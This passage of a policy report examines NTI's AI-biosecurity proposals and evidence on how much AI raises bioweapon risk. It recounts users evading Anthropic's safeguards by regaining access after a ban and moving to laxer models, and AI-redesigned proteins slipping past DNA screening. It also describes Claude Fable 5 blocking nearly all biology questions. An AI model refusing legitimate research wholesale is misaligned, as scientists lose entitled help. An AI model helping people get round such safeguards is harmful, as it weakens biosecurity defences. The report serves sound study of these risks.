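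Carter and Butchello anticipated much of this. They count peer review and reproducing results as legitimate reasons for access, and they ask funders to provide cheap or free hosting. They also argue that an API can widen access, because many scientists lack the computers or skills to run a downloaded model. These measures help with cost and convenience, but they don't give a young researcher a reason to restrict access when an open release would do more for their career, so funders and universities would also have to change what they reward.

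The checks could also be unfair. Carter and Butchello acknowledge that tests of legitimacy tend to favour people at rich, established institutions over those at new or poorly funded ones, especially in the Global South. They propose flexible criteria and, as one interviewee suggested, having a person rather than a computer make the judgment, which would be fairer but more expensive.

The hardest problem is that many risky tools are already public. Carter and Butchello accept that developers cannot take back a whole model once they have released it. Writing for NTI in February 2026, Yassif replied that the biggest opportunity lies in future data. Most of the data needed for the next generation of biological models does not exist yet, so laboratories could protect it from the start. Yassif does not want to remove existing data from the internet, which would probably fail and would harm useful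 research.

Some evidence supports this approach. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) point to two biological models that did worse on virus-related tasks because their developers had left certain viral data out of training. The group, which includes researchers from Johns Hopkins and RAND, proposes five levels of protection for data, with no restrictions on the vast majority of it. They acknowledge that they would have to revise the scheme if models no longer needed the sensitive data.

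General-purpose AI may make such limits less useful. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from an industry body for leading AI developers, warns that frontier systems may increasingly be able to use public information to approximate what restricted tools do. Managed access would then delay the spread of a new tool's capabilities, perhaps by a few years, and do little about tools already in circulation. That delay could still be worthwhile if the burden on ordinary scientists stays small.

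### The evaluation group

In the summer of 2026 NTI and Concordia AI started a third working group, with technical input from SecureBio, an American biosecurity nonprofit. Its members, from China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States, test what AI systems can do in biology. Developers use such tests to decide whether to strengthen safeguards or delay a release. NTI warned at the launch that without consistent reporting, people may attribute a difference in results to the model when it comes from the test.

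Two laboratories can test the same model and get different results because one gave it extra tools, more time to reason or easier tasks, or compared it with less skilled people. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026) gives the example of a model set to "high" rather than "max" reasoning effort, which can change its score. Testers don't always report this setting.

The tests also measure different things. A capability evaluation measures how well an AI system performs set tasks, while a safeguard evaluation checks whether its protections stop it from giving harmful help. A model that refuses every dangerous request may still have the underlying knowledge. An uplift study compares how people perform with and without AI, so its results depend on the participants and the other resources they can use. A low score may mean the model is weak or the test was too crude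 to find its strengths. None of these methods directly measures biological risk, which also depends on an attacker's skills, materials and aims.

The group plans to publish a research agenda, a common classification of tests and a template for reporting them. It will also run an exercise in which participants decide how to respond to the same test result. The exercise may be especially useful because it could show whether companies disagree about the evidence or tolerate different amounts of risk.

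Outsiders will have trouble judging how well the group works. Participation is by invitation, NTI does not publish the membership, and participants are not allowed to reveal who said what. They can discuss only public information, so the group cannot compare the confidential results on which companies base many decisions. It will not certify models or rule on whether a company should release one. These limits may be necessary to get Chinese and American testers into the same discussion. A good reporting template would still be useful, though companies would be free to ignore it.

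### What governments and companies have adopted

Some of NTI's ideas are in use, though it is often hard to show that NTI was the cause. For example, IBBIS and Microsoft use tiered access to control who can see sensitive data from a study of how AI-designed proteins can evade DNA screening. They announced this in October 2025, three months before NTI published its framework. NTI deserves some credit because it created IBBIS, but the framework drew on such cases and can't have inspired them.

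The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, is planning managed access for its own AI system. At meetings in November 2025 and March 2026, it discussed how to include responsible users everywhere. Andrew Hebbeler, formerly of NTI and now at CEPI, sits on the Forum, and CEPI staff contributed to NTI's framework. Carter and Butchello note that CEPI had already committed to a managed access platform, so the two organizations probably influenced each other.

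NTI's most specific request in the United States has been for a law requiring every DNA supplier to screen its orders. Carter and colleagues recommended legal requirements in October 2023. President Biden's executive order of the same month tied screening to federal research funding, and the joint submission of April 2024 called for rules covering everyone else. NTI and many other groups have had success in promoting the principle of screening, but the White House policy of November 2026 still covers only federally funded research.

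The European Commission has hired a consortium led by FAR.AI to help it test AI for biological and other dangers. SecureBio is part of the consortium and does not list NTI among the members. NTI could have some indirect influence on that testing if SecureBio applies what it learns in NTI's evaluation group. In the British case, the visible borrowing is by NTI, whose plan for the group links to guidance from the UK's AI Security Institute.

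NTI also announced two side events at the sixth session of the Biological Weapons Convention's working group on strengthening the treaty, one of them about AI and the life sciences. Such events give NTI a chance to persuade diplomats, but they are not evidence that any government has taken up its proposals.

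## The dispute over how much AI raises biological risk

NTI makes four claims about AI and biology: AI will lower the barriers to making a biological weapon, it could help someone make a worse agent than nature has produced, this could happen within a few years, and safeguards can keep the danger under control. People can accept some of these claims and reject others. For example, someone might agree that AI helps amateurs but doubt that any of them will cause a catastrophe, or accept the first three claims but think the safeguards are already failing. The timing claim is the hardest to assess because NTI's forum gave no probability for it in its July 2025 statement.

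### Two NTI articles from September 2026

On 10 September 2026, Anthropic published an account of people using its Claude models for worrying biological research. David Stiefel, a director at NTI | bio, responded the next day in *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*. He complained that the debate is often between people who see little to worry about and people who see an existential threat to humanity, and that both rely more on assumptions than evidence. He wrote that readers should "neither dismiss these findings nor overreact to them". He considers the risks manageable because companies, researchers and governments are investing in safeguards.

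That advice is sensible, but it would apply at almost any level of risk. Stiefel did not estimate the danger or say what evidence would make him more or less worried.

His colleague Nathan Paxton made a more unusual argument two weeks later, in NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit*. Paxton noted that biological weapons are slow and unpredictable, so it isn't obvious why a government would want them. The decision depends on the government's goals and its fears about rivals. Citing the political scientist Robert Jervis, he argued that leaders tend to assume the worst of each other and that suspicion in one area spreads to others. If the United States tries to keep China out of a technology that prominent Americans say could end humanity, China may see a threat and reconsider what it believes about American intentions, including on biological weapons.

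AI could therefore make biological weapons more likely even if it were useless for building them. Paxton argues from general theory and offers no evidence that Chinese officials have changed their minds. If he is right, public warnings about AI and bioweapons, including NTI's own, could add to the suspicion he describes.

### The sceptics' case

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a political scientist at George Mason University, made the fullest argument that skill limits weapons development in her 2014 book *Barriers to Bioweapons*. She studied past weapons programmes, including the Soviet and American ones, and found that even well-funded teams struggled because much of the work depends on tacit knowledge, the know-how people pick up from colleagues in the lab. Filippa Lentzos has similar reasons for her doubts about bioterrorism. If they are right, a chatbot doesn't give attackers what they lack,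 because it supplies only text.

Jasper Götting, a researcher at SecureBio, suggested in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that such knowledge may be called tacit only because people need years of practice to hold all the scattered pieces in mind, and that an AI model can hold them all. His team wrote a test of practical troubleshooting in virology. OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of the expert virologists who took it, on questions in their own specialties, according to *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

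After making a pathogen, an attacker must still produce enough of it and release it effectively. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 14 people with a chemical weapon, sarin, in the Tokyo subway in 1995, and Transformer reports that a more competent release could have killed hundreds or even thousands. AI agents are already good at some kinds of logistics, so they might help with the release, the step the cult handled badly. Götting thinks researchers understand this side of the problem less well than the laboratory side.

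A lack of motive may also limit the risk. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare. "Most people don't want to do terrorism," said David Manheim, who founded a nonprofit that works on long-term risks. "They're busy." David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, has argued on his blog that effective altruists exaggerate the chance of biological extinction, partly because hardly any group has both the competence and the wish to kill everyone. His claim is about extinction, so an attack that killed a million people would not disprove it.

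History also supports the sceptics. The deadliest biological attack in modern American history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024), a Washington think tank, said that terrorists and lone attackers have had limited success because biological weapons are complex. It also said that states were unlikely to mount large attacks soon, because such weapons are unwieldy and imprecise.

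There have been fewer than two dozen biological attacks in history, according to Steph Batalis of Georgetown University. With so few cases, she said, it is hard to know whether people are stopped by lack of knowledge or by something else. If the barrier is lack of knowledge, the rarity of past attacks is a poor guide to a future with AI, but if it is something else, AI may not change much.

### The more alarmed view

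Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worries that a large number of people might kill millions if they had an easy way to do it. Today the people with the motive rarely have the skill. He argues that a powerful AI would give them the skill, and that sooner or later one of them would act. Because his argument doesn't depend on there being many attackers, the rarity of terrorism is only a partial rebuttal. But the argument assumes that the AI would make the whole job easy, including the physical work.

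Official and semi-official opinion has also moved towards alarm. After a public meeting in June 2026, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense made AI the sixteenth technology priority in its plan for American biodefence. The Commission's *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) calls AI's effect on the field a "fundamental transformation" and asks for investment in both safeguards and AI that detects and treats disease. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that the Institute for Security and Technology polled over 100 national security specialists, and 70% said AI meaningfully raises the risk of someone developing a bioweapon or will do so within two to three years. Because the question combined the present with the near future, we can't tell how many think AI meaningfully raises the risk now.

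### Trials with novices

The best-known early test was a 2024 RAND study by Christopher Mouton and colleagues, in which 36 people in small teams planned a fictional biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and an AI model. Experts then judged the plans. AI made no statistically significant difference, and the plans had serious flaws either way. The models are now very old, and they sometimes refused to help, so the result is weak evidence of what an attacker could do today with a model whose safeguards had failed.

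More recent models help novices a great deal with biology work done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) covers ten people without a scientific background, who answered written questions over two months, and 47 with scientific training and programming experience, who did longer coding tasks. Across eight sets of biology problems, novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it, and they beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. But they did worse than the AI models working alone, so human involvement sometimes reduced accuracy.

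Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public experiment on whether AI models help novices in a real laboratory. Their organisation, Active Site, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use the internet only. Both groups worked for eight weeks without a teacher on five tasks that resemble steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. The AI companies' safety filters were off.

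Four people with AI finished the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). At growing cells, 69% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55% without it, and those with AI succeeded about six days sooner. They also got further through 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62.

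So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers calculated that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing the core tasks. They also provided the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to find, and never asked anyone to carry out the whole process. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that people learn bench work better by watching it and supports Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's position. But more than half of the group without AI taught themselves to grow cells, a task that experts had expected to depend on a mentor.

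The trial's funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry group, and Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder that also donates to NTI. A weak effect suits AI companies better than it suits a biosecurity funder, so it is reassuring that both funded the trial and neither controlled its design.

Hardly anyone had expected such a weak result. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists beforehand. The median forecast was that 27% of the people with AI would finish the core tasks, and the virologists were furthest off, with a median of 40%. Learning the real figure only slightly lowered their estimate of the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage, from 0.3% to 0.2%.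 Both estimates include laboratory accidents.

The forecasters expected only 7% of people with AI to succeed if someone repeated the trial with 2026 models. That estimate may be too low. Participants in the original trial mostly used models such as o3 and Claude Opus 4, which are several generations behind current ones, and AI has often improved on biology tests faster than forecasters expected.

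### Help for experts

The Effective Altruism Forum post *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* argues that novices are the wrong people to study. Trained biologists need less help and can recognise a wrong answer, so AI is likely to make them dangerous first. Most of the biosecurity experts who spoke to Transformer were also more worried about sophisticated actors than about amateurs.

The evidence on how much AI helps experts comes mainly from AI companies. In one 2026 Anthropic trial, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 on planning tasks with AI and 0.37 with only the internet, though none of their plans was fully workable. OpenAI's *Accelerating biological research in the wet lab* reports that GPT-5 made a standard laboratory method 79 times more efficient over several rounds of real experiments with the start-up Red Queen Bio. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing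 Report* found that a later OpenAI model gave experts meaningful help on dual-use tasks but still needed a person's judgment.

Anthropic uses two risk thresholds for its models. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known chemical or biological weapons. It crosses the higher one if it can replace the few specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. In September 2026 the company treated Claude Mythos 5.1 as past the lower threshold as a precaution and judged it below the higher one. It said the risk of catastrophe from known weapons was low but not negligible with safeguards in place.

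Biology experts who tested the model rated its help at a median of 2 out of 4, meaning it saves an expert meaningful time. They found it very strong on logistics, but it offered few original ideas and tended to overstate how well its plans would work. In another exercise, teams with AI designed a defence against an invented crop disease. Graders couldn't reliably tell the work of plant disease specialists from that of general microbiologists, and seven of nine participants said they couldn't have done the task without the model. If AI can also help generalists match specialists in planning an attack, a state would need fewer rare experts.

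Anthropic's confidence is also declining. In June the company said its judgment that Mythos 5 fell below the higher threshold was "much less clear" than for earlier models, and that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. An independent *Review of the CB risk determination* agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably falls below the higher threshold. But the reviewers objected that Anthropic may have relied on fewer than ten experts and had disclosed no outside check on this part of its assessment. With so few experts, one or two different opinions could change the result.

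### AI-designed proteins and viruses

The claim that AI could produce worse agents depends more on specialised biological tools. A 2025 paper in *Science* by Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues, many of them at Microsoft or DNA screening organisations, described the redesigned proteins that evaded DNA screening software. The Washington Times (2025) noted that the Microsoft team both bypassed and fixed the protections.

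The patched software's 97% detection rate for the variants most likely to work matters more than its 72% average, because a protein that doesn't work is no use to an attacker. The result is only partly reassuring, because the software still missed about 3% of those variants, and the team predicted by computer which variants would work and did not make them. The study found a weakness in a defence that NTI relies on, but it did not show that anyone could turn a redesigned protein into a weapon.

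In August 2026 a Stanford team reported that it had used generative AI to design a synthetic virus. Bettelheim and Owens describe this as the first time the technology had created an organism not seen in nature. The team worked on viruses that infect bacteria, and such viruses may one day help treat antibiotic-resistant infections. The result makes NTI's claim about new agents more plausible because it shows that AI can design a whole working virus. Designing one that spreads among people and makes them seriously ill would be much harder, since human bodies and immune systems are far more complicated than bacteria.

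### What Anthropic and Google disclosed

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases of biological research that could support weapons development. Anthropic withheld the names of the countries and institutions.

| Research | What Claude did | What the safeguards did |
|---|---|---|
| Making chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity | Later helped to edit research papers | Blocked the original grant application |
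| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Helped with data analysis and study planning | Kept the researcher on weak models |
| How orthopoxviruses, the smallpox family, evade immunity | Drafted a whole grant application in about an hour | Did not block it |
| Designing molecules based on animal venoms | Helped build a database and design software | Mostly did not block it |
| Redesigning toxins | Helped with the redesign and progress reports | Mostly did not block it |

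These cases are good evidence that scientists, some of them on state-supported projects, want American AI models enough to evade Anthropic's restrictions, but they are poor evidence of harm. Anthropic says the people involved are working scientists and does not claim that they intended harm. All five projects could have peaceful uses, and the venom researchers said they were looking for painkillers and antidepressants. Anthropic also examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It says the cases are not evidence of imminent biological threats aided by Claude.

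These cases also show little about uplift, because there is no comparison with what the same scientists would have done without Claude. Anthropic judged that its models gave the bird flu researcher mainly clerical help, and drafting a grant application in an hour saves time.

Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the disclosure before its release, found its examples "chilling", according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Stiefel was more encouraged, because Anthropic had detected and disrupted each case. That view overstates how well the safeguards worked, since the operator of the platform behind the chikungunya request regained access within days of a ban and later sent sensitive questions to less strict models from other companies. Stiefel also wrote that there is now clear evidence that some people will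 try to misuse AI, a stronger claim about intent than Anthropic made in its biological cases.

Google's disclosure is a better example of apparent bad intent. According to Paxton, the company reported a single user who tried to create a guide to developing a bioweapon. The report does not show whether the user could have followed the guide, or how many others tried without Google noticing.

### Which premises have weakened

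The evidence counts most strongly against the early sceptical view that AI offers little beyond a search engine. Novices with AI now beat experts on some written tests, and experts save time by using it. These findings support NTI's claim that AI lowers barriers with respect to knowledge and planning.

The argument about hands-on skill has held up better, at least for novices with 2025 models. It is less persuasive for trained biologists, who already have the skill and may lack only time or knowledge of a neighbouring field. There seems to be no published laboratory trial comparing experts with and without AI, a serious gap because many people think experts are the main concern.

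Nobody has publicly tested whether AI would help with mass production or release, and a realistic test would be reckless. Experts gave Mythos 5.1 high marks for logistics, which is a reason to trust this barrier less, but they rated plans rather than results. The September disclosures provide more evidence about the motives of states than about those of terrorists, and they do not weaken Thorstad's doubts about extinction. NTI's claims about worse agents and timing are also untested, and rest on expert judgment and extrapolation from work such as Stanford's.

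### How RAND and Johns Hopkins compare

RAND takes nearly the same position as NTI. According to *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026), RAND's August 2026 report describes AI-enabled bioweapons as potentially catastrophic but manageable. Steph Guerra, the lead author, said that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". RAND proposes nine measures to control access to dangerous information, make weapon materials harder to get, spot misuse early and deter attackers. It counts public health preparedness as part of deterrence, since an attack is less attractive if the target can contain it quickly. RAND's proposals cover more than Stiefel's article, which is mostly about safeguards on AI.

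Tom Inglesby of Johns Hopkins puts more weight on government. He told Bettelheim and Owens that the public needs to know someone is reviewing the most powerful American models for major national security risks. AI companies now consult federal officials voluntarily. NTI also asked for mandatory testing in its 2024 joint submission with Johns Hopkins, so he and NTI differ mainly in emphasis.

Many sceptics could support much of this. Manheim and Batalis both think most of the useful work on biological risk has little to do with AI, and Batalis would start by fixing basic gaps in biosecurity and biodefence. DNA screening and faster outbreak detection would be worth having even if AI added very little risk.

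The size of the risk matters much more for restrictions that burden ordinary scientists. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that Claude Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked because dangerous requests can look like normal research. Biologists with harmless questions vastly outnumber attackers, so a block like that could slow a lot of useful medicine. It would be justified if AI were close to giving a small group the means to start a pandemic, but not if Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is right about how much of the work people can only learn by doing it.
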